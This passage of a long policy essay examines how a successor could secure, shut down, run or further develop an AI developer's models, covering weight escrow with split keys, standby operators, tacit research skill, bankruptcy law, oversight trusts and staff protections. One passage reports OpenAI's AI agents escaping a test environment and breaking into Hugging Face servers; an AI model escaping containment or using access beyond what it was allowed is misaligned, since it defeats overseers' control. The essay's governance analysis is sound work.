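| Computing contracts | The right to switch off rented machines | Enough chips to answer users | Many more chips, for months at a time |
| Staff | Security and on-call engineers | Engineers who run the service and its filters | Researchers who know why colleagues made earlier choices |

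### Running the existing model

A model needs no cooling once it is switched off, but a thief can still copy its weights and run them elsewhere. A successor at the first level therefore has to find every copy, including any at cloud companies, and replace every key the outgoing staff knew.

A successor with the model's weights, the serving code and enough chips could keep answering users for a time, because weights don't wear out. The safeguards would need more attention. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round its safeguards. Anthropic relied partly on monitoring to catch attacks, and kept customers' data for 30 days to study those attacks. A successor with the same weights but nobody to monitor and study attacks would run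 a more dangerous service.

The model would also fall behind its rivals. jhallard, who has worked on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, estimates in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a model the government seized would no longer be among the best within three months. Within a year it might be worse than what skilled hobbyists can run at home. This would matter a great deal for defending networks against attack, but might make no noticeable difference to an office that uses the model to sort letters.

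### Putting weights in escrow

An escrow agent could hold a model's weights much as it holds source code. A deposit of weights is easier to keep current, because a released model's weights normally stay the same until the developer replaces them. The serving code, filters and keys change more often, and the developer would have to deposit them separately.

The agent could verify the deposit by loading the weights on separate machines, running the evaluation suite and comparing the answers with those of the live service. Both the agent and the successor would need expensive chips.

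The main objection is that every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. The developer could encrypt the deposit and divide the key among five people so that any three could unlock it. A single dishonest holder could not then release the weights, and the successor could still open the deposit if one holder were unreachable. Someone would still have to test occasionally that three holders could open it.

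### When access ends but the developer has not failed

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company responded by disabling both models for all customers. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report from that night, notes that Fable had been on general release for less than a week. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

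The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government may have had evidence it did not share. It later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

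Customers therefore lost the models for almost three weeks. A standard escrow agreement would probably have given them no right to the weights, because Anthropic had not become insolvent, closed the business or abandoned its software. A broader release condition, such as seven days without service for any reason, would have covered the case, but handing the weights to a foreign national would probably have broken the same order. A fallback would have helped more, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models, and a customer that had already tested its work on an older one could have switched to it.

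A similar order could disable a successor. According to jhallard, a meaningful share of staff at frontier laboratories are on visas or have dual citizenship. A successor whose only filter specialists were foreign nationals could lose their help in an afternoon. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. In a readiness exercise, an overseer could have the successor run the service for a day without its foreign staff.

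A successor that owns a model may still need the government's approval, in practice, to release it. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government reportedly approved a wider launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such steps amount to licensing, although the president's order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licence. The government reportedly finished its framework for vetting new models in August but did not publish it, so a successor could not look up what it would have to do.

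### Skill that nobody can seize

Developing the next model depends most on people. According to jhallard, no laboratory has a settled recipe. Researchers choose the settings for expensive training runs partly by instinct, and some experiments succeed for reasons they can't explain. Much of the most valuable knowledge is tacit and "by definition, can't be seized and transferred".

The people who have that knowledge can leave. California employers cannot use non-compete agreements to stop them, and many core researchers are already so rich that more money would not keep them. A government that replaced the chief executive still could not make researchers stay or work hard.

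jhallard imagines the US government forcing a laboratory to remove restrictions from a model. Work slows, and then three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended. Managers spend their time reorganising, investors and customers lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

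However, who leaves would depend on the reason for the takeover. The researchers in this story object to what the government wants, but the same people might be the first to join the successor if a trustee dismissed an operator for neglecting safety.

The essay's best real example is Meta, which hired researchers from rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up. Leicht's *The Moonshot* adds that xAI was renting its computing power to Anthropic while internal disputes troubled Meta's lab. Both companies had money and chips, so those are evidently not enough. But poor management could explain their trouble just as well as a lack of tacit skill.

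The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a more hopeful view. It argues that a partnership of countries it calls "AI bridge powers" could build frontier models. If such a partnership succeeded, it would show that a new organisation can learn to build these models, but not that one could do so quickly while already responsible for an incumbent's systems.

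jhallard's essay is strong because it also explains why its argument may stop holding. Laboratories are trying to automate their research. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives supervise automated research would resemble a defence contractor, which governments know how to manage. The numbers are illustrative, and jhallard does not claim to know whether AI can replace the core researchers. If it can, a government that waited might gain control of the laboratory without causing it to fall behind the frontier.

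That would make an operator easier to replace, but it would also remove a safeguard, because researchers who can halt a project by leaving have some power to stop executives from misusing it.

### AI agents in place of departed experts

By late 2026 AI had automated a good deal of the work at frontier laboratories, but people still directed most of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components with humans still involved. The news site Decrypt reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

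The 88% figure favours jhallard's main argument over the counterpoint, but it is a rough measure because steering could mean correcting a serious misunderstanding or choosing between two adequate options. A successor would need to know how many of those changes a competent newcomer could have steered, which the figure doesn't show.

In November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark is in some tension with the October finding, although AI could make experts more productive without making them replaceable.

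Agents can already do some of the work alone. InfoQ's *Google Optimizes Agent Development Kit's 200K-line Python Codebase Overnight* (2026) describes how Gemini 4 Argon worked unattended for 11 hours on a large Google codebase and produced two accepted improvements, one of which cut the software's loading time by 21%. Loading time is easy to measure, so the agent could check whether a change had helped. A researcher choosing which of two training methods to pursue for the next year can't test the choice as quickly.

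AI agents' abilities are also changing fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so an overseer should review any list of irreplaceable posts at least once a year.

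AI might be able to rebuild expert knowledge in mathematics. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians proved that their list of these groups was complete, in more than 500 articles covering some 15,000 pages. By 2024, many of the experts had grown old or died. A contributor to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a mathematicians' forum, thought it hopeless to ask people to convert the proof into a form that a computer could check, but suggested that AI might manage it.

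Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. They wrote about 43.1 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, the most serious of which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明* (2026), a Chinese account of the project, a key claim in a 1986 proof was false. The project's team worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, to repair the argument with a new theorem, building on theory that Solomon had published in 1976.

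A separate project at Tsinghua University shows that such agents can recover implicit knowledge. Han (2026) explains in *AI写下近百万行代码* that mathematicians often leave out conditions that fellow specialists would assume. The Tsinghua system had to write each one down, and in doing so it resolved a conflict between the definitions in two classic texts. When it found something doubtful, it stopped and referred the question to a person.

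These projects are strong evidence that AI can turn a good archive into a working capability much faster than people can, but weaker evidence that it can replace experts altogether. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors, and some of the original experts were still alive to help.

Lean also checked the agents' every step quickly and reliably. The scientists who tried to remake Fogbank had no such check, and agents with the same records might also have made the material too pure. AI research falls between the two. Programmers can test much of the code in minutes, but may discover a bad training decision only after running thousands of chips for weeks.

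A successor that planned to fill its gaps with AI agents would also have to make sure it could keep using them. jhallard mentions reports that xAI's staff used Anthropic's Claude for programming until Anthropic cut them off, and the June order shows that a government can also cut off access. The incumbent's own model would be a poor choice if the trustee had removed the incumbent for failing to control it. The successor would be safer with a second model it could run on its own machines.

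### A correct record that people may not understand

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, proving 30,300 smaller theorems along the way. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job thought we learned nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what this kind of checking can now do.

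Lean confirms that each line follows from earlier ones, but it does not identify the few ideas that make the proof work or explain why a more obvious approach fails. Nobody can simply read the proof to find out, because Axiom's 43.1 million lines would take about 1,500 days, or six working years, at one line a second for eight hours a day. People also have to judge whether the formal definitions match what the original authors meant, which the Tsinghua team counted among its main difficulties.

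A successor to an AI developer could inherit a working system that its staff don't understand. Its agents might give it training code that runs, passes every test and has a complete history of changes, while nobody on the staff could predict the effect of changing the mix of training data. An overseer can test for this by asking the staff to make such a prediction, with reasons, and then running a small experiment. If the predictions are usually wrong, the staff don't yet understand the system.

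### What bankruptcy law leaves uncertain

If a developer went bankrupt, a successor would probably have to buy what it needed from the bankruptcy estate, the property and rights available to pay the company's debts. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) warns that it may be hard to establish what an AI company's estate contains. The company may own its code but depend on licensed data, other firms' models and rented machines. American courts have decided almost no cases on the subject. The bankruptcy of Builder.ai, which began in 2025, did little to clarify it because the case focused more on alleged fraud.

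Section 365(n) protects a customer whose supplier fails. But an AI developer is also a customer of the companies that license data and software to it. If the developer goes bankrupt, section 365(c) may prevent it from transferring a non-exclusive licence without the licensor's consent. Courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can even keep such a licence for its own use.

| Where the case is heard | Can the company keep a licence that it could not transfer? |
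|---|---|
| Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, which include Delaware and California | Only if the licensor consents |
| First and Fifth Circuits, which include Massachusetts and Texas | Yes, unless it actually intends to transfer the licence |
| Bankruptcy court for the Southern District of New York | Yes if the company still runs itself, but not if a bankruptcy trustee has taken over |

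A developer could therefore lose a data licence in California that it would have kept in Texas. Under the New York approach, replacing the managers with a bankruptcy trustee could itself cause the company to lose the licence.

A successor could own a model's weights outright and still find them too risky to use. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* points out that some data licences let the data's owner terminate them if the developer becomes insolvent. Courts have not decided whether using a model trained on that data would then be unlawful. A bankruptcy sale can free the buyer from many claims about the old company's conduct, but it may not protect against a new copyright claim each time the buyer uses the model.

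The code may also have less legal protection than it appears to. Morgan Lewis notes that copyright may not cover material that AI generated without enough human authorship. If AI wrote most of a developer's training code, a buyer might have to rely on trade secret protection, which ends once the code is no longer secret.

A successor could also lose the best written evidence of why the engineers made their choices. Spencer Fane describes a market for failed companies' chat archives, code histories and project records, which other AI developers want as training data. A bankruptcy trustee who has to raise money for creditors might sell these records to one bidder and the weights to another. The records are likely to contain legal advice, other companies' secrets and personal information, so lawyers would need to review them before any sale.

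The developer can reduce these risks while it is financially healthy. Spencer Fane advises it to write data licences that specify what happens to the data and the weights if it becomes insolvent, and to record where each dataset came from. An overseer could ask for that record and check the licences for the datasets that would be hardest to replace.

### Turning a failed company into a national laboratory

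*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders that Schneier reposted in August 2026, proposes a public successor. If the two companies failed as businesses, the government would take them over and split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The computing side would run like a public water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners.

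The third level of takeover would require the government to transfer nearly everything in the inventory. Much of the computing capacity may exist only as contracts. jhallard describes frontier laboratories with purchase commitments worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, which the government would have to take on or renegotiate.

The split would create a conflict over chips, because training a model can occupy for months the chips that the utility needs to serve the public. Within a single company, the chief executive can decide who gets them. The law creating the new laboratories would need to specify who decides, to avoid a stalemate like the one over the Fogbank plant.

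Staff would be the hardest part to transfer. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objected leave. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) called the workforce the biggest hurdle in an earlier plan for publicly owned AI, because hiring leading experts takes more than higher pay. Lockwood also rejects the idea, in *The national security case for public AI*, that a government could find "more affordable mission-driven staff" for this work.

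Schneier and Sanders partly answer the concern about pay by noting that OpenAI began as a non-profit and that people joined it for reasons besides money. Pay elsewhere would also fall if the whole industry had collapsed, so a public laboratory might keep many of its researchers, but if only one company had failed, its rivals could hire the best of them within weeks. The government could avoid civil service pay scales by having a contractor employ the researchers, as it does at America's nuclear weapons laboratories.

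Timing may matter as much as pay. The proposal takes effect only after the markets have rejected a company, and researchers with other offers would probably start leaving while it was still in decline. Before the first of them resigned, a government that wanted this option would need to know what each company had, who could use it and which contracts would survive a sale.

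## Which duties could be made conditions of an AI trustee's mandate

A developer has little reason to tell an overseer what a successor would need unless it has a duty to. Anthropic and OpenAI both answer to bodies with a public mission, but each body's main power is to choose company directors.

### The bodies above Anthropic and OpenAI

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it described five trustees who would have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers.

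The trust has its own attrition problem. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the original five trustees. In January 2026 two founding trustees finished their terms and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, joined. By August he had left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in July and the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October, which still left one seat empty. New trustees therefore need a record of what their predecessors asked the company, what it answered and why they accepted the answer.

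The trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. When *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the arrangement in October, one of those four seats had been empty since May. The trust had therefore chosen three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. A mandate should set a deadline for filling such vacancies, because a trustee that delays an appointment can lose its majority.

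In October Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects and removes a majority of the board, while a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining, but the trust's share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Once the founders' share lapses, the board would divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, according to KSL's Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?*. These rules settle who would vote after the founders leave, but they don't prepare anyone to run the models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily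 management or strategy under the filing.

An AI trustee should be removable, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to some extent. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that reading is right, many of the people who can overrule the trust work for Anthropic, the company it oversees.

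Outsiders could not check much of this until recently. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), Anthropic attached the trust and founder agreements to its filing. loops had also asked for a voting agreement that appears to bind the trust. Rijo lists a stockholders' agreement among the exhibits, but nothing called a voting agreement.

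OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, with the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee of the Foundation can also halt a model's release. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so if they had dismissed that board, they would largely have been dismissing themselves.

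Neither body has the engineers' working knowledge, so a duty to keep a successor ready has to bind the operator as well as the trustee, through a contract between them or a clause in the company's charter. Anthropic's trust may already have part of what it needs. As Morley and colleagues describe it, an agreement with the company lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees could probably already ask for a list of posts that only one person can fill. The company could much more easily refuse a request to pay for a standby operator.

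### What AI law makes developers write down

Two duties in the European Union's AI Act look useful to a successor. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to regulators on request. The documentation must cover how the company trained and tested the model and why it made its key design choices. Companies must also tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

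Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to keep the system's documentation available to national authorities for ten years after it goes on the market. If the provider goes bankrupt or closes before then, each member state decides how the documents remain available. Article 18 was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later.

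Article 53 covers the frontier models but has no similar rule for a developer that fails. The documentation it requires goes to regulators, who must keep it confidential, so a successor has no right to see it. Even a complete file would not contain the weights or the code. As a starting point, a drafter could require the developer to give its overseer the same file, which it must already keep, whenever the file changes.

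The US Congress was still debating a federal AI law in autumn 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. They must keep for five years whatever they redact from these publications. The law does not name anyone to take over the redacted material if a developer closes.

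In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed stronger federal rules. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, give an independent evaluator access to an unredacted copy and certify each year that they had followed their safety framework. These duties concern whether a model is dangerous or its developer careless. No duty it proposes for developers would require them to show that somebody else could run their models or shut them down.

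### Seven candidate duties

The table lists seven duties a mandate could impose. "Now" means that a trustee and an operator could agree to the duty by contract and carry it out with existing organisations.

| Duty | Precedent | Proof of compliance | Level of takeover | Can a mandate require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly knowledge-risk assessment | Koeberg's scoring of nuclear staff | The overseer rescores a random sample | Mostly operation and development | Now |
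| Minimum number of people with each critical skill | The bus factor in software, and the British nuclear baseline | Each named person does the task unaided while a tester watches | All three | Now for the number, but nobody can compel individuals to stay |
| Current records | American reactor rules | Outside engineers do a real task from the records | All three, if the records cover them | Now |
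| Verified deposits of weights and code | Source-code escrow | The agent rebuilds the service and compares it with the live one | Operation, and a start on development | Now for code, but weights probably need a new, very secure custodian |
| Standby operator | ICANN's standby registries | Named staff, reserved chips and money set aside | Shutdown and operation | Now for shutdown, but operation probably needs a new institution |
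| Timed handover tests | FDIC data-room tests | An independent tester measures the time and result | Whichever level the test covers | Now for shutdown, and for operation once a standby operator exists |
| Staff free to brief the overseer | Laws that protect whistleblowers | Private interviews, and a review of any later discipline | All three | Now for the permission, but nobody can compel candour |

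### Counting the people who can do the work

The yearly assessment is the least demanding duty and the easiest to begin with. It would take managers some weeks and disclose no confidential information to anyone beyond the operator and its overseer. But it mainly produces a list, so a mandate should require other duties as well.

A more demanding condition would set a minimum number of people who can do certain tasks. The mandate could list the tasks in a schedule, starting with those a successor needs for a safe shutdown, such as finding every copy of the weights and replacing the access keys. For each task, the operator would name three people who had done it without help in the past year. At least one more such person should work for another organization, because a dismissed operator might take all three with it.

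Courts generally won't make anyone work for an employer they want to leave, so the duty has to fall on the operator. The operator could have a week to report dropping below the minimum and six months to train or hire a replacement.

If staff resigned together in protest, the operator would be in breach overnight. A limit on releasing more capable models would make sense while too few people could control the existing ones. This would hold even if the staff left because of a foolish decision by the trustee, though penalising the operator may then seem unfair. A fine would not make sense, because it would take money the operator needed for hiring.

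### Testing whether people understand the system

An operator can meet a headcount requirement with people who supervise AI agents but could not explain what the agents built. Theoretical computer science now has the same problem with research papers. AI has made it much easier to produce a paper on an important problem without understanding it, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a leading conference in the field. STOC was worried about authors who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

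For its 2027 meeting, STOC requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes with each paper. At least one human author must appear in the video and explain the problem, the main ideas in the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides but not to generate the presentation. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

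In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow expects the video rule to show that at least one author understands the paper. He thinks a fake video would be too expensive for now and that reviewers could probably recognise an AI-written script. He also worries that the videos could disadvantage non-native English speakers.

The rule is an experiment, and STOC won't announce its decisions on the papers until February 2027, so we don't yet know how well it separates authors who understand their work from those who don't. The rule also has a weakness as a model for operators, because a recorded talk lets the speaker choose what to explain. Someone could learn to describe a training system fluently without being able to repair it.

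An overseer could do better by making the session live. It would choose a component at random and give the engineer responsible an hour to explain how it works, what would break without it and why the team rejected the obvious alternative. A specialist from outside the operator would ask questions. The engineer would also predict the effect of a small change, which the team would then try. To reduce the bias that worries Fortnow, engineers could answer in their own language or at a whiteboard, and the examiner would mark only the content and the prediction.

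Twenty such sessions a year would take only a few days of each engineer's time. The overseer could also use them to test the records by asking a second engineer to explain the same component from the files alone.

### Deposits that don't help thieves

Splitting the key to an encrypted deposit of weights among several holders makes theft much harder. Suppose that in any year a thief has a 5% chance of corrupting or robbing each of five key holders, independently of the others. If every holder has the whole key, the thief has a 23% chance of getting it. If the thief needs parts from any three holders, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

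Splitting the key among five holders, any three of whom can open the deposit, also makes it harder for a successor to open. If each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable, there is roughly a 1% chance that the successor can't find three. That risk seems acceptable, but the estimate assumes the holders are independent. It would be far too low if all five worked in one building or used the same company's safes. Splitting the key also doesn't protect the weights while the agent has them unlocked for testing. The test needs guarded machines with no internet connection, and the agent should erase the unlocked copy afterwards.

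The operator could also deposit only instructions and access keys, without the weights, if a successor would just have to shut the model down. The overseer could keep a fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does, so that a successor could later confirm that the operator had handed over the right model. This arrangement fails if the operator destroys the weights or moves them abroad, so whether to require a deposit of the weights depends on whether the overseer is more worried about theft of the weights or obstruction by the operator.

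I expect theft to be the greater danger for most models in 2026, because a stolen copy can't be recalled, while users of a missing model can usually switch to another.

Whichever the drafter chooses, anyone who holds a deposit should meet the same security standards as the operator. Anthropic's framework proposes a similar rule for evaluators and others with privileged access to models.

According to loops, Anthropic has to notify its trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. A deposit might count as such a transfer, so the mandate should state in advance that the trustee consents to the deposit.

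### Finding a standby operator

Every candidate for standby operator has drawbacks. A rival developer has the skills, but it would see the incumbent's secrets and gain if the incumbent failed. A government laboratory can vet its staff, but might struggle to hire people who know how to serve a model to millions of users. A cloud company has the chips and may already store the weights. But Rijo reports that the companies that sell Anthropic computing power also lend it money and buy its shares, so they could lose heavily if a trustee dismissed Anthropic's management.

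A new non-profit funded by several developers might avoid these conflicts. It could practise on each developer's older models, which are less dangerous and less secret. It would still need time to recruit, so if its mandate required a full standby service in the first year, that service would probably exist only on paper. The trustee could start with a team that can secure and stop a model, then add the ability to run it.

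The cost of a standby service could favour large incumbents. Suppose it costs a developer $50 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so at that rate the service would cost it less than 0.1% of a year's revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million would pay 10%. Large companies might welcome a rule that their smaller rivals could not afford.

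A threshold would help smaller developers. Anthropic proposes to cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. But a company just above the threshold would still pay a much larger share of its income than Anthropic would. Charging developers in proportion to revenue would be fairer, and several small ones could share a standby operator.

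A trustee could choose an independent tester by borrowing an idea from Anthropic's framework, which suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random.

### Easy replacement and political capture

A standby operator would also make it easier for the wrong people to take over. If a trained replacement team were ready, a government that wanted a model to spy on its critics would have less reason to fear the researchers resigning.

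The mandate can make a takeover harder to abuse by limiting it to listed grounds and requiring a court to confirm that they are met. Anthropic suggests similar limits on a regulator, which could act only on listed violations and might have to sue to obtain a remedy. Publishing each order to transfer a model, with the reasons, would make a pretext easier to spot. These safeguards depend on courts and a press that the government doesn't control, so they are weakest under governments that control both, where the danger of abuse is also greatest.

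The risk from capture rises with each of the three levels of takeover. Someone who captures a team that can only secure and stop a model gains little new power, although the threat of a shutdown could be used for blackmail. Capturing a team that can run the model provides a working service, and capturing one that can also develop it further provides much more. A drafter who worries mainly about capture should therefore require readiness to shut the model down everywhere, and readiness to run it only where losing the service would do serious harm.

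### When a shutdown is better than a transfer

Shutting a model down is often safer than handing it to a new operator. If the trustee dismisses an operator because its model has behaved dangerously, a successor that knows the model less well is unlikely to control it better. A shutdown is also often safer if the people who maintain the safety filters have left.

The harm a shutdown causes depends on how quickly users can switch to an alternative. An office that uses the model to summarise letters can change to another developer's model within days. A hospital that has built its records system around the model, or a company that relies on it to detect attacks on its network, may need months. The mandate could list the users who would need this long and require the standby operator to serve only them. This would take far fewer chips than the full service, and the operator would have fewer users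 to monitor.

The trustee should check the list every year by asking each user to run on its fallback for a day. Users that manage without trouble can come off the list. If no users remain on the list, the mandate no longer needs a successor at the second level.

Shutting a model down is also easier to reverse than transferring it, provided somebody keeps the weights safe. A trustee's order to stop a model could therefore take effect at once, while an order to transfer it could wait for a court.

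### Letting staff speak to the overseer

A trustee learns about weaknesses mainly from the operator's staff, who may fear for their jobs if they talk. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge such a case afterwards (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a marketplace for AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

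OpenAI described a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three feared that the way the company talked about their dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

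Both accounts could be partly true. Somebody can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Outsiders can't tell without the policies, the messages and the investigation's findings.

To make the next dispute easier to settle, a mandate could name the people at the trustee, and at any evaluator the trustee appoints, with whom staff may discuss anything, including trade secrets. Those people would have to keep the information confidential, and the operator could still punish leaks to anyone else. If the operator wanted to discipline a staff member within a year of such a discussion, it would first have to show its evidence to an independent reviewer, who would have 14 days to decide whether the discussion was the real reason. In urgent cases, the operator could suspend the person's access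 on full pay during the review.

Existing law doesn't go this far. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with relevant responsibilities, but it doesn't list private trustees or outside evaluators as recipients. Anthropic's framework would also ban retaliation for reports to "other appropriate recipients", and a legislature that adopted it could define that phrase to include trustees.

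Even with full protection, some people will keep quiet out of loyalty or because they own shares in the company. The trustee should therefore interview a random sample of staff each year, as well as those who volunteer. If it interviews everyone in a small team, managers can't easily work out who raised a problem.

### One condition in full

The clause below combines a standby operator with timed tests. The "appointing body" is whoever can remove the trustee, and "Schedule A" lists the users who could not manage without the model.

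A mandate could require the trustee to appoint, within six months of its start, a standby operator that the AI's operator does not own or control, and to replace it within 90 days if the appointment ends. Without help from the operator's staff, the standby would have to be able to secure every copy of the model's weights and stop the model within 24 hours of the trustee's order. It would also have to be able to run the model for users listed in the mandate, with working safety filters and monitoring, within 21 days of a court-confirmed transfer order. The operator would provide the records, training and supervised access that the trustee reasonably requests for this purpose within 30 days of each request, and pay the trustee's costs. An independent tester chosen by the trustee would test the shutdown within nine months of the mandate's start and the transfer within 18 months, then repeat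 each test at least every 12 months. The tester would give the operator no more than ten working days' notice and report to the trustee and the appointing body within 14 days. If a test failed, the tester would identify the cause and repeat the test after 90 days. If it failed again and the operator had contributed to the failure, the operator could not release a more capable model until the test succeeded. If the standby alone had caused the failure, the trustee would have to replace it within 90 days. The rules on failed tests would not yet apply to a fault that the operator had reported in writing before receiving notice of the test, provided it had given a repair date within six months. This protection would last until that date and could be used once for each fault. If the trustee missed a deadline by more than 60 days or failed to enforce the rules on failed tests, the appointing body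 would have to remove it within 30 days and transfer its powers to a replacement named in the mandate.

The deadlines are judgements that a drafter should adjust. The 24-hour deadline is short because a thief could copy the weights quickly once the operator's staff knew they were leaving. The 21-day deadline is slightly longer than the interruption Anthropic's customers had in June 2026, but those customers could use other models. Users in Schedule A might need a much shorter limit.

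The penalty in paragraph 5, like the restrictions on Wells Fargo, costs the operator money without cutting off existing users. The tester has to identify the cause of a failure because otherwise a rival acting as standby operator could fail on purpose and stop the incumbent from releasing its next model.

Under this clause, an operator could still let its preparations lapse the day after a successful test and face no penalty for about 15 months, because the next test could be a year away and the repeat another 90 days after that. It could gain up to six more months by reporting the fault just before the test. A trustee that found this too long could add a short unannounced drill, such as asking the standby team to locate every copy of the weights by the end of the day.

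Paragraph 7 would be the hardest part to add to Anthropic's trust, because the trustees choose their own successors. Morley and colleagues explain that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its stockholders can enforce the trust's terms, but they mention no one who can do so on behalf of the public. A drafter would need to give that power to someone outside the company, such as a state attorney general. Otherwise only the operator and its owners could enforce the clause, and they have the most to lose from making the operator replaceable.
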